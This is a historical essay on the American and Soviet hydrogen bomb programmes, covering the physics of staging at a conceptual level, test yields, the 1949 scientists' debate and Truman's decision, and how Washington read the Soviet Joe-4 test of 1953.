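# The Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Test of 1953 and the Push for Ever Larger Nuclear Weapons

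## What is a hydrogen bomb, and why could its yield keep growing?

A hydrogen bomb is a nuclear weapon that works in stages. A fission bomb, which gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms, explodes first and sets off a separate charge of fusion fuel, which releases energy as light atoms join together. The United States tested the first full-scale device of this kind, code-named Mike, in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion (Americans called it Joe-4) in August 1953, and its first staged bomb in November 1955. Between those two Soviet tests, in July 1954, the American physicist Edward Teller told a government committee about designs for weapons roughly a hundred and a thousand times as powerful as Mike. Neither country ever exploded anything on that scale, though both tested bombs more powerful than Mike. The main question is how much of this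 growth came from fear of the other side and how much from the fact that bigger bombs had become possible.

The yield of a nuclear explosion is the energy it releases, expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT and a megaton is a million. Yields are usually compared with that of the fission bomb the United States dropped on Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. The U.S. Department of Energy's official list, *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), gives that bomb's yield as 15 kilotons. It killed at least 70,000 people, according to *An unearthly spectacle* (2021) by Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons. Damage grows more slowly than yield, so a bomb with a thousand times the yield destroys less than a thousand times the area. Still, yield was the number that designers, generals and politicians argued about.

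### Fission, fusion and the size of a bomb

Fission and fusion both turn a little mass into energy. The physicist Hans Bethe, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950) to clear up misconceptions in the daily press, started from Einstein's E = mc², which gives the energy released from the difference in mass before and after the reaction. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons, or 6 × 10¹³ joules. Dividing that by the square of the speed of light gives a mass loss of about 0.7 grams.

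Splitting uranium converts about one part in a thousand of its mass into energy, and the easiest fusion reaction between heavy forms of hydrogen converts about four. Fusion fuel therefore releases a few times more energy per pound, but that difference is far too small to explain the jump from kilotons to megatons. The jump comes from how the two fuels behave when a designer tries to use more of them.

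Fission is a chain reaction in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. The chain continues only when enough fuel is close together, so a bomb designer must keep the fuel unable to react until the chosen instant. This gets harder and more dangerous as the amount of fuel rises. The explosion also blows the fuel apart, which stops the chain with much of the fuel unspent, and that fuel was the scarcest thing the nuclear industry made. These problems set no sharp limit on yield, but each increase costs more and carries more risk. The American test called King, at 500 kilotons, appears in the Energy Department's list as the largest fission device.

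Unlike fission fuel, fusion fuel can be kept safely in one place in any quantity, because atomic nuclei repel one another and join only at temperatures of many millions of degrees. Deuterium, the most useful form of heavy hydrogen, is abundant in ordinary water. In principle, a designer who could ignite the fuel could make the explosion as large as anyone wanted by adding more of it.

In the 1940s the only thing on Earth hot enough to light it was an exploding fission bomb.

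### The people and the institutions

Work on the idea began in 1942, inside the wartime project that built the first atomic bombs. Enrico Fermi, who built the first nuclear reactor, first suggested that a fission explosion might ignite fusion in a second fuel (Chadwick 2026, *The spark of the Super*). The idea stayed for the next decade at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that opened in 1943, where staff called the planned weapon the Super.

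Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born theorist, pursued Fermi's suggestion for the next ten years with a persistence that some colleagues admired and others found exhausting. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos during the war and afterwards became the scientist the government consulted most on nuclear weapons. Bethe, who had led the laboratory's theoretical division, had grave doubts about the hydrogen bomb but later worked on it.

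After the war Congress handed the work to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which developed and built the country's nuclear weapons from 1947. A panel of scientists, the General Advisory Committee (GAC), advised the agency and was chaired by Oppenheimer until 1952. Its early members included Fermi and I. I. Rabi, a Nobel laureate from Columbia University who would become one of Teller's most consistent skeptics. Lewis Strauss, a financier who served as an AEC commissioner and later as its chairman, favored building the hydrogen bomb. According to Air Force Magazine (2015), Strauss first brought the possibility of such a bomb to President Truman's notice by going to the executive secretary of the National Security Council.

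Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, opened in California in 1952, and Teller shaped it from the start. The Strategic Air Command (SAC) was the part of the US Air Force that would have delivered the bombs to the Soviet Union.

Andrei Sakharov was the central Soviet scientist. He contributed basic ideas to the first Soviet thermonuclear bombs, managed the design of the largest one, and came to feel partly responsible for the deaths that fallout from testing would cause. He worked at Arzamas-16, a closed laboratory that was the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos.

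### How staging removed the ceiling

Large yields were part of the plan from very early on. Wellerstein notes that by October 1944, ten months before Hiroshima and almost five years before the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb, researchers at Los Alamos were doing calculations on fusion bombs of 100 megatons. Chadwick gives worry about a German fusion weapon as one motive for the early work. But the 100-megaton figure came from the physics, which set no natural limit on yield, rather than from anything about Germany.

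The first design, which historians call the Classical Super, was simple. A powerful fission bomb would ignite one part of a mass of fusion fuel, and the burning would spread through the rest. To get a larger explosion, designers could "just add more deuterium," as Alex Wellerstein and Edward Geist (2017) put it in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*. But the burning would not spread, because the fuel lost energy faster than the reactions supplied it. Successively better calculations, done first by human "computers" and then by machines, all led to the same conclusion.

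In January 1950, shortly after the first Soviet atomic test and against the advice of the GAC, Truman directed the AEC to develop thermonuclear weapons, although nobody yet knew how to make them. For about a year, the program had his backing and much of the best talent in American physics, but no workable design.

In February 1951, Stanislaw Ulam, a Polish-born mathematician at Los Alamos, proposed keeping the fusion fuel separate from the fission bomb and using the bomb's energy to compress it. Teller then saw that radiation from the bomb could compress the fuel better than the shock of the blast. Highly compressed fuel burns much more readily, so it could gain more energy than it lost, which the fuel in the Classical Super could not. The two men set out the idea in a report of March 9, 1951, and in April Teller worked out the energy balance more fully with a colleague, Frederic de Hoffmann.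 Designers call the fission bomb the primary, the separate fusion charge the secondary, and their separation "staging." The whole scheme is called the Teller–Ulam design, and its technical details are still secret.

A long quarrel followed over who deserved the credit. Teller refused to put his name beside Ulam's on the patent and stayed away from the Mike test. Chadwick collected the opinions of scientists who had been involved and averaged them to about two-thirds for Teller and one-third for Ulam, though he added in a footnote that no professional historian would be foolish enough to try this. Teller's standing as the bomb's inventor later gave weight to the proposals of 1954.

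In a staged weapon, the fission bomb ignites the secondary, and its size no longer determines the total yield. A designer who wants a larger yield can use the same basic design with a larger secondary, which can take much of its fuel from cheap and abundant material. A large secondary can also set off a still larger third stage. The first Soviet staged bomb, RDS-37, yielded 1.6 megatons in November 1955, and by the end of that year a minister in the nuclear program had proposed a version of many tens of megatons. Wellerstein describes the plan as the same design with a lot more fuel.

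Before they developed staging, Soviet designers had been struggling to bring a single-stage bomb, an enlarged relative of Joe-4, up to 1.8 megatons. RDS-37 used, by Wellerstein and Geist's account, about a quarter of the nuclear explosive material that this bomb needed, and its yield could be raised further, unlike the single-stage bomb's. The designers dismantled the older model and reused its materials.

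The name "hydrogen bomb" suggests that fusion supplies most of the energy, but often it does not. Fusion also produces many fast neutrons, which in most designs cause a great deal of further fission around the secondary. About four-fifths of Mike's yield came from fission. This is why most large hydrogen bombs are also very dirty, meaning that they produce large amounts of radioactive material. It is also why the amount of fusion alone cannot settle whether a device was a "true" hydrogen bomb. That depends on whether the device was staged, because staging allowed the yield to keep growing.

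Physics sets no ceiling on the yield of a staged weapon, but the bomb still has to fit into an airplane or onto a missile. Designers judge a weapon by its yield per pound, which they can improve only so far, so a larger yield eventually requires a heavier bomb. The limits on a staged weapon are therefore what an aircraft or missile can carry and what use anyone would have for the bomb.

### The tests in order

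The American yields below come from the U.S. Department of Energy and the Soviet ones from the Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Weapons Tests and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, a compilation based on the list that Russian ministries published in 1996. Dates are local. (The American list runs on Greenwich time, which puts Mike on October 31 and Bravo on February 28; on the Pacific atolls it was already the next day.)

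| Date | Explosion | Country | Type | Yield | Multiple of Hiroshima |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 6, 1945 | Hiroshima | United States | Fission | 15 kilotons | 1 |
| August 29, 1949 | First Soviet test | Soviet Union | Fission | 22 kilotons | 1.5 |
| November 1, 1952 | Mike | United States | Staged, experimental | 10.4 megatons | about 690 |
| November 16, 1952 | King | United States | Fission | 500 kilotons | about 33 |
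| August 12, 1953 | Joe-4 | Soviet Union | Single-stage, part fusion | 400 kilotons | about 27 |
| March 1, 1954 | Bravo | United States | Staged | 15 megatons | 1,000 |
| November 22, 1955 | RDS-37 | Soviet Union | Staged | 1.6 megatons | about 107 |
| October 30, 1961 | Tsar Bomba | Soviet Union | Staged | 50 megatons | about 3,300 |

Mike came nine months before Joe-4 and was 26 times as powerful. It obliterated the island of Elugelab, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*. Even King, which used no fusion, was more powerful than the Soviet bomb. Because Mike had already taken the United States into the megaton range, the Soviet test of 1953 could not have pushed it there, contrary to some popular accounts. If a Soviet explosion set off the American hydrogen bomb program, it was the test of a 22-kiloton fission bomb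 in August 1949, five months before Truman's order. Joe-4 may have changed what the Americans did next, but that is a narrower claim and harder to test.

Soviet yields did not catch up quickly. When both countries suspended testing at the end of 1958, the largest Soviet explosion on the list was 2.9 megatons, less than a third of Mike's yield and a fifth of Bravo's. Bravo was the highest-yield test the United States ever conducted. The United States was therefore already far ahead for most of the 1950s, even as Teller asked for larger explosions. The Soviet Union took the record only in October 1961, seven years after Teller's proposal.

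Test yields are an imperfect guide to what each side could build. Soviet crews deliberately tested RDS-37 at about half its full power. They did the same with Tsar Bomba, a 100-megaton design that Sakharov altered to reduce the fallout. Bravo's yield, by contrast, was well above what its designers expected. A larger explosion also did not always mean a more usable weapon. Mike was an experimental device of about 80 tons, with extensive refrigeration to keep its fuel liquid, and no bomber could have carried it, while Joe-4 was small enough to drop from an airplane. From August 1953 until the Americans tested lighter staged bombs in the spring of 1954, these two tests left it unclear which country was ahead in deliverable fusion weapons.

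## Why did American scientists split over the hydrogen bomb in 1949?

The Soviet Union tested its first fission bomb on August 29, 1949. An American plane over the North Pacific picked up radioactive debris, and President Truman announced the test on September 23. Physicists had been predicting a Soviet bomb about five years after Hiroshima, but Los Alamos had planned on 1952, and the news shocked the government. The Soviet bomb used no fusion, but within two weeks of Truman's announcement a member of the Atomic Energy Commission proposed building the Super, as the hydrogen bomb was known, in response.

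Until then, work on the Super had made little progress. According to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), Teller later estimated that only three senior physicists had worked on it between 1947 and 1949, for a combined eleven months. The GAC had approved that pace, and the armed forces had not asked for the weapon. On August 23, six days before the Soviet test, Teller listed subjects for a coming meeting at Los Alamos and put the hydrogen bomb last.

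The proposal came from Lewis Strauss, then one of the AEC's five commissioners. On October 5 he urged his colleagues to make a "quantum jump" and, if necessary, to commit as much talent and money to the Super as the country had to the first atomic bomb. He also took the idea to Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC. Two Berkeley physicists, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, had independently reached the same view. They told McMahon on October 10 that the Soviet Union would have trouble matching American production of fission bombs and so had every reason to pursue the Super instead. They added that Pyotr Kapitza, a leading Soviet physicist, was an authority on the light elements involved.

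This reasoning about what the Soviets might sensibly do rested on very little information. John Manley, the associate director of Los Alamos, told his staff that American ignorance of Soviet work was "so nearly complete" that the laboratory should stop assuming any Soviet timetable and go as fast as it could. Teller wrote the same week that if the Russians demonstrated a Super first, "our situation will be hopeless."

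### What the General Advisory Committee advised

The AEC turned to the GAC with a list of questions. Should it concentrate on fission bombs or pursue the Super? Would the United States use a Super if it had one? Would one be worth 2, 5 or 50 existing bombs? Eight of the nine members met in Washington from October 28 to 30. (The chemist Glenn Seaborg was in Europe. He had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect of a tremendous effort on the Super but could not conclude that the country should not make it.)

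Several members changed their minds in late October. On October 21 Oppenheimer had written that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon," though he disliked the idea of relying on it. James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, had told him the country would build it "over my dead body." On Saturday, according to the diary of David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, Fermi thought one had to explore the weapon, and Rabi thought the government would go ahead whatever the committee advised. By Sunday nobody at the meeting would endorse the project. Oppenheimer, Bethe and others later credited Conant with leading the opposition.

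The General Advisory Committee (1949) wanted more fission bombs, and its members did not object to nuclear weapons as such. Its report began by asking the AEC to study new plants for fissionable material, step up work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, and continue with the "booster," a fission bomb that uses a little fusion fuel to raise its yield.

The members agreed on much about the Super. They wrote that once designers had solved the problem of ignition, "there is no limit to the explosive power of the bomb itself" except what delivery imposed. A bomb small enough for an aircraft might have some hundreds of times the effect of existing weapons and damage hundreds of square miles, and a ship or submarine could carry a larger one. They thought an "imaginative and concerted attack" on the problem had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Designers would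 have to explode a bomb to know whether it worked, and they might need many tests. The members saw no prospect that smaller Supers would be economical compared with fission bombs. All of them hoped the country could avoid developing the weapon, and all thought it wrong "at the present moment" to commit to an all-out effort.

The odds turned out to be about right because staging, which nobody could have foreseen in 1949, replaced the Classical Super, the design the committee was considering. The committee was wrong about small hydrogen bombs, which staging later made practical.

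The members disagreed over whether the country's promise not to build the weapon should be unconditional. Six of them, including Conant, Oppenheimer and Lee DuBridge, the president of Caltech, signed a majority annex saying that it should. They wrote that the bomb would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing bombs and damage an area 20 to 100 times as large. It "might become a weapon of genocide," and they believed that nobody should ever produce it. They doubted that the Russians would have one within a decade, and argued that if the Russians did use one, American atomic bombs could answer it to comparable effect. They also thought that by holding back, the United States could set an example that would put "some limitations on the totality of war."

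Fermi and Rabi signed a separate annex that condemned the weapon more harshly than the majority did, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light," though their policy was more conditional. They wanted the president to declare the program wrong and at the same time invite other nations to join in a pledge not to develop such weapons. The pledge would need no inspectors, because no country could be sure of having a Super without testing one, and instruments outside its borders would very probably detect the test. Like the majority, they thought the existing atomic stockpile was enough for retaliation.

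Galison and Bernstein find both annexes poorly argued. If a Soviet refusal would release the United States from the pledge, then an American Super must be worth having once the Soviets had one. Yet Fermi and Rabi also held that fission bombs would be enough. No member explained why a project the committee had approved at low priority since 1947 became intolerable just as others wanted to speed it up. The AEC had asked mainly about priorities and pace, but most of the committee answered that the weapon should not be built. Robert LeBaron, who headed the Pentagon's liaison committee with the AEC, complained to Manley that he could not understand the fuss about accelerating a program that already existed.

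The commissioners split three to two, and Lilienthal (1949) set out their views on November 9 in *Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President Truman*. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth advised against developing the hydrogen bomb "at this time." Strauss and Gordon Dean, a lawyer, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controlling weapons of mass destruction, and to develop the bomb if that failed.

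### Arguments about size

The moral objection depended on how big the bomb would be. A fission bomb could destroy a naval base or a factory district and leave much of the surrounding region intact, but a bomb that devastated hundreds of square miles would kill whoever lived there. During the weekend meeting, Oliver Buckley, the director of Bell Laboratories, said he saw no moral difference between x and y times x. Conant replied that there were grades of morality.

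Buckley still signed the majority annex, but his point became one of the advocates' best arguments. McMahon made it at length in *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, a letter from November 1949. He saw "no moral dividing line" between one large explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage. Either one Super or 143 fission bombs, he wrote, might scorch 1,000 square miles. He also suggested that the attacker could warn a city's inhabitants to leave.

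DuBridge wrote to Lilienthal in December that one could object to the Super without calling it immoral and the atomic bomb moral. Whatever the country's moral position already was, he argued, a great step forward in "weapons of terror" could only worsen it. McMahon weakened his own comparison of the two weapons when he praised the Super's strategic advantages. He said it was easier to deliver than a fleet of fission bombs and would do its damage within a few hours, so on his own account using one was not the same act as using the other.

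Supporters and critics of the Super also disagreed about whether it had enough suitable targets. Moscow covered about 120 square miles and Leningrad about 110, by figures that McMahon accepted, and critics could find only two or three Soviet cities large enough to need a Super. DuBridge thought that thirty fission bombs would do the job on any realistic target. He also thought that a Super delivered by ship would favor the Soviet Union, since the United States had more important ports to lose. McMahon answered that there were other targets, including troop concentrations, a fleet, the Baku oil fields, strings of airfields, and factories scattered around a city. A fission bomb had to explode within about a mile of its target, whereas a Super could miss by ten miles and still destroy it. He also argued that an attacker who used Supers on the big industrial areas would free hundreds of fission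 bombs to hit the enemy's air bases and weaken its retaliation, which is a real military advantage, but only for the side that strikes first.

The armed forces were less sure than McMahon about what they would do with the weapon. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the GAC that its chief value would be psychological. LeBaron admitted that military analysts had not yet thought deeply about its use, but this did not worry him. In his experience "the existence of a weapon" always produced new ideas for using it, and he said that ideas for battlefield use were only now appearing. John von Neumann, the mathematician who did many of the calculations for the Super, went further. According to Oppenheimer, he said, "I don't think any weapon can be too large."

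The economic argument turned on tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that the Super of 1949 seemed to need in quantity. Reactors could make tritium only by giving up some production of plutonium for fission bombs. DuBridge worked through the exchange:

- A Super with 1,000 times the energy of a fission bomb would destroy about 100 times the area.
- It would need as much fissionable material as four fission bombs.
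- The tritium would take up reactor time that could have produced four more, so one Super would cost eight fission bombs.
- After further costs in time and effort, the Super would be only two to three times cheaper per unit of area destroyed.

Even DuBridge, who opposed the Super, calculated that it would bring a small saving, but he thought the saving was too small to justify building the weapon. The AEC told Truman that Supers might add little to the area the country could destroy by 1956. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), however, expected the new weapon to do more damage at high yields for the same ore and factory capacity. These estimates deserve little weight because nobody had a working design.

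McMahon thought the GAC had contradicted itself by claiming that ordinary atomic bombs could retaliate just as well as the Super and also that the Super was a wholly new order of destruction. He saw no reason to treat the Super as uniquely horrifying if the first claim was true, or to doubt its military worth if the second was. The two claims are consistent only if most of the added destruction was militarily useless, as the opponents believed. That was a judgment about targets, and the military analysis that might have settled it did not exist.

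### Arguments about speed

The advocates thought most of this was irrelevant. They mainly argued that the Soviet Union would build the weapon whatever the United States did, and that coming second would be disastrous.

Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, gave this case in numbered premises on November 25. The weapon was probably feasible, and the Russians were competent to make it. They had known the principle for years, and since development might take only about two years, a program that they had already started might be nearly finished. A "government of atheists" was unlikely to hold back on moral grounds. If the United States renounced the weapon, the Kremlin would not believe it, and if the United States later changed its mind in the middle of a crisis, the change might look like a hostile act. He recalled that in June 1945 a scientific panel that included some of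 the GAC's own members had recommended work on thermonuclear reactions. (The panel consisted of Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton. Strauss did not mention that in September 1945 it had advised against building the bomb.)

The Joint Chiefs argued that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not, and that an American decision to abstain would not stop anyone else. McMahon added that if the Russians got the Super first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain," while an American lead gave at least a chance of survival.

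Strauss and Smyth debated the question on a single sheet of paper. Strauss asked whether the Soviets were capable of building a Super and whether it was reasonable to assume that they might try, and Smyth wrote yes to both. Strauss then asked whether the United States could afford not to have one. "I don't know," Smyth wrote, and asked whether the country could afford the international situation for which it was partly responsible.

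The bomb's opponents had no good answer to the claim that the Soviets would go ahead regardless. Oppenheimer told Alvarez over lunch that the Soviets would build the bomb if the United States did, and would not if it held back. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, talked with Oppenheimer that autumn and came away asking how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons for hoping that the Soviets would match American restraint. He also found no sign that Soviet leaders hesitated over their own decision. The advocates were right that the Soviets would go ahead, but the physicist Herbert York later disputed their claim that coming second would have been fatal.

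Fermi and Rabi's pledge did not depend on trusting Stalin. McMahon objected to it on technical grounds. He had heard that the fusion fuels would leave nothing for distant instruments to register, so only the blast of a full-sized test would reveal a Soviet violation. He added that detecting the test would be of little use if the United States was far behind by then. He also thought it absurd to accept a "mere paper pledge" after three years of insisting on inspection for fission bombs. His point about timing was the stronger one, though Fermi and Rabi had not proposed giving up the atomic stockpile, and a pledge need not have stopped theoretical work.

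Bundy interprets their idea as a proposal for a thermonuclear test ban and considers it the great missed opportunity of the affair. He found no record that anyone in the government asked either man to elaborate on it, and the staff who prepared the papers for Truman did not study it. Strauss and Dean had also wanted to approach Moscow before going ahead, and McMahon wanted Truman to address the United Nations. No American official raised the question with a Soviet official.

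Some objections were strategic rather than moral. Conant wanted larger conventional forces in Europe and feared that the Super would look like a cheap substitute for them. Lilienthal similarly complained to Truman that Americans already placed too much faith in atomic weapons. Smyth argued for waiting because the president could reverse a decision not to build more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

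### What Truman ordered

The debate took place almost entirely in secret. A senator mentioned the Super by accident on television on November 1, and a front-page story in the *Washington Post* followed on November 18. Truman responded by forbidding government employees and scientific advisers to speak about it in public. The ban mainly restricted opponents of the bomb, because most of the prominent ones were advisers. The GAC's members kept quiet after their meeting, which Rabi later regretted, while Teller, Lawrence and Strauss lobbied Congress and the Pentagon. Harold Urey, the discoverer of deuterium, was not an adviser and was free to warn the public in January that the Soviets would probably demand surrender if they alone had the weapon.

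Truman also appointed a committee of three: Lilienthal, Acheson and Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense. Johnson favored the bomb and Lilienthal opposed it. The committee met once in December and didn't meet again for more than a month. By January 19 Truman had read a longer paper from the Joint Chiefs and told Acheson's office, through an aide, that it made a lot of sense. By then newspaper columnists were writing about the dispute, and McMahon was passing on threats that a member of his committee would speak out on the floor of Congress. Truman wanted to act before a public debate forced him to. Two of the three commissioners who had opposed the weapon were wavering.

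The three men met for the second time on January 31, 1950, agreed to recommend proceeding, and took their recommendation to Truman the same day. Their meeting with him lasted seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could do it, and everyone nodded. "In that case, we have no choice," he said, according to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy. "We'll go ahead."

Truman's order was narrower than the next day's headlines, which said he had ordered the bomb built. In his letter to Lilienthal, now in the *Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, he directed the AEC to determine whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible. The AEC and the Defense Department would jointly set the scale and pace of the work. According to the State Department's *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, work on the casing and the aircraft was to go on at the same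 time. The order did not specify a yield or a number of bombs. In public, Truman said only that the AEC would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. On the same day, he ordered a review of the country's aims in peace and war, which became the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), a founding statement of American Cold War strategy.

The political scientist Warner Schilling subtitled his classic article on the decision "How to Decide without Actually Choosing." He argued, according to Lauder's *The Burden of the Bomb*, that presidents make the smallest decision they can to keep the most alternatives open. The wording of the order fits that argument well. But Acheson had tried to state explicitly in the order that any decision on production would come later, and he dropped the statement when Johnson objected. He understood that if the scientists showed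 that the weapon worked, production would almost certainly follow.

Fear of the Soviet Union clearly influenced Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb, since his own question at the meeting was about Russian capability. Galison and Bernstein also point to his concern about Congress and public opinion, and call the outcome virtually inevitable. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* (Ross 2026) reports that the president in Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025) "plainly detested" nuclear weapons and acted under considerable anti-communist pressure at home. *Truman, The Bomb and Free Will* (Horgan 2026) takes from the same book Truman's remark that it was not easy to order a weapon "that will kill ten million people." Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the two options he had but should have asked for others.

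The order addressed the danger of getting the bomb second, but it did not settle how large a bomb the country needed or what the bomb was for.

### Fuchs and the end of the argument

On February 1, Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs had been a Soviet spy. Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, had worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946 and attended a conference on the Super there in April 1946. He had confessed a few days earlier, but the news reached Truman too late to influence the order he announced on January 31.

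The Fuchs case influenced what came next. Strauss told J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, that it would strengthen the president's position and make other physicists careful about what they said in public. The AEC did not mention the hydrogen bomb in its press release, but newspapers announced that Fuchs had given away its secrets, and Senator Millard Tydings said that Fuchs had saved the Soviets a year or more. Oppenheimer doubted it, because there had been so little to give away in 1946. If the Soviets had made progress with what Fuchs told them, he said, "they were marvelous indeed."

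On March 10 Truman secretly approved preparations to produce hydrogen bombs, before anyone knew whether one could work. Galison and Bernstein attribute his decision partly to Fuchs and partly to a bleak new study of what atomic bombing could achieve against the Soviet Union. The decision came close to committing the country to mass production, which the January order had left open.

Public opinion did not push Truman into building the hydrogen bomb. A poll taken around the time of his January announcement found 73 percent in favor of building it and 18 percent against, but people divided almost evenly on whether to seek an agreement with the Soviets first. By March, 68 percent wanted to try for international control before going ahead, though most expected the attempt to fail. *The Hydrogen Bomb and International Control* (1950), prepared by McMahon's own staff at the Joint Committee on Atomic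 Energy, made the case for trying early. It raised the possibility that the weapon would be easier to control before it existed, and that the opportunity would pass once it did.

Opposition among scientists lasted a few more months. In February twelve physicists, including Bethe, asked the government to promise never to use the hydrogen bomb first. Bethe told the director of Los Alamos that developing it was morally wrong and bad for national security, and that only a war might change his mind. In June North Korea invaded the South, and in the autumn China entered the war. Bethe agreed to consult on the project, but he still hoped the bomb would prove impossible.

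## What did the Soviet test of August 1953 show, and how did Washington read it?

Georgi Malenkov became Soviet premier after Stalin died in March 1953. On August 8, in a long speech about the state budget, he told the Supreme Soviet, the country's legislature, that the United States had "no monopoly in the production of the hydrogen bomb." He also complained, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Newsletter* (1953), that American conduct contradicted the principles of arms limitation that Dwight Eisenhower, Truman's successor, had set out in April. The Soviet Union exploded its first weapon that used fusion four days after the speech.

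Washington took the claim calmly. Time magazine called it "something of a dud" and reported none of the shock of 1949. Eisenhower heard the news and left an hour later for a vacation in Denver without commenting. Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado dismissed the claim as "manufactured propaganda," according to *A Hydrogen Bomb by Any Other Name*, an excerpt from an essay by Wellerstein published by History News Network. Lewis Strauss, whom Eisenhower had made chairman of the AEC that summer, told reporters that the United States had never assumed the Soviets were unable to build the bomb and had started its own program for that reason, according to the agency's official history, Hewlett and Holl's *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*.

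Officials could stay calm because they knew about Mike, but the public knew very little. The AEC had planned to say only that its 1952 tests included experiments "contributing to thermonuclear weapons research," and in May 1953 Eisenhower had decided that government statements should not mention thermonuclear weapons at all. Newspaper readers therefore had nothing reliable to compare the Soviet bomb with.

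### The test and the two announcements

The bomb exploded on the morning of August 12 on a tower at the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan, with a yield of about 400 kilotons. It vaporized the tower and left a crater surrounded by lumpy yellow glass, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014).

The Soviet designers called the device Sloika, after a layered Russian pastry. Layers of fusion fuel and uranium surrounded a core of enriched uranium, and chemical explosives squeezed the assembly. The core's explosion started fusion in the layers, and the fusion released fast neutrons that split more uranium. Fission supplied about 80 percent of the energy.

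The Air Force's long-range detection system picked up the first signs of the explosion, and the news reached Strauss that night. Earlier that day, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had told a news conference that the United States had no evidence of a Soviet hydrogen bomb. The government then kept silent for a week, because any announcement would show Moscow how quickly and accurately the Americans could detect a test, and because nobody could say what kind of bomb it was until aircraft had collected debris. Strauss didn't immediately tell even his fellow commissioners, but worked with the White House staff to draft statements for various contingencies.

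According to Hewlett and Holl, Strauss went to New York on the morning of August 19 with C. D. Jackson, one of Eisenhower's special assistants, to see the president. Eisenhower was reluctant to announce anything, and approved only a brief statement, for later use, that the Russians had conducted an atomic test. At eight in the evening, scientists from the detection system came to Strauss's office in Washington and told him that the test had certainly involved both fission and fusion. At half past ten he learned that Moscow radio had announced a hydrogen explosion. Strauss rewrote the statement to mention thermonuclear reactions, but Eisenhower's order meant he needed permission to release it. Eisenhower was by then on a plane to Denver, and Strauss could not clear the text until almost midnight.

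United Press' *Soviets Report Blast While Counseling West Not to Become Alarmed* carried both governments' statements on August 20. In its communiqué, the Soviet government announced that it had exploded one type of hydrogen bomb, many times more powerful than an atomic bomb, for "experimental purposes." It said there was no reason for alarm, accused "certain foreign circles" of using the news to speed up the arms race, and repeated its call for a ban on atomic weapons under international control. *Pravda* and *Izvestia* printed the communiqué on their second pages under a two-column headline, while some American newspapers used the headline "REDS TEST H-BOMB."

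Strauss had said that the test "involved both fission and thermonuclear reaction" and that American tests in the Pacific in 1951 and 1952 had involved similar reactions, but he had not called it a hydrogen bomb. His description fits both a fission bomb with a little fusion fuel and Mike. He could not have been more specific on the evidence he had that night, but few readers would have noticed the difference.

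### What the debris revealed

A nuclear explosion vaporizes the bomb, and the vapor condenses into radioactive dust that drifts with the wind. From Kazakhstan the prevailing westerlies carry it across Siberia toward the Aleutians and Alaska. American aircraft had patrolled the edges of Soviet territory since late 1948 to collect such dust. (Strauss wanted to conceal how well this worked, but United Press explained the method, including the route of the winds, in its report of the test.)

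The dust preserves a partial record of what happened inside the bomb. Fission leaves a mixture of lighter radioactive atoms that differs somewhat depending on whether the fuel was uranium or plutonium. Fusion releases faster neutrons than fission does, and these produce some kinds of atoms that fission neutrons rarely make. By comparing the quantities of these atoms, chemists can estimate how much fuel the bomb contained and how much of it burned. They can also get some idea of whether the fission and fusion took place close together or apart, which might let them tell a layered bomb from a staged one. Any country that can collect the dust can use this method, and De Geer and others have since argued over whether Mike's debris could have revealed the secret of staging. De Geer (1991), *The Radioactive Signature of the Hydrogen Bomb*, took up the question in response to an article in the Bulletin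 of the Atomic Scientists (1990).

The government gave the measurements to a panel of four physicists, Enrico Fermi, Richard Garwin, Lothar Nordheim and Hans Bethe, who led it. Bethe and Fermi had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and Garwin and Nordheim had worked on the American one.

The panel finished its report, *Analysis of Joe-4*, on September 11. Only parts of it have been released, which Wellerstein and Geist describe. The panel found that the bomb had used highly enriched uranium, with no plutonium, and had produced "a substantial thermonuclear reaction." It estimated how much uranium the bomb contained and how much of its energy came from fusion, and speculated about its internal arrangement. It concluded that the bomb had a single stage. The panel believed the designers had used fusion to "boost" a fission explosion, making it powerful and efficient, much as the Americans were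 doing on a smaller scale with the booster that the GAC had supported in 1949. Bethe later called the bomb "a glorified booster."

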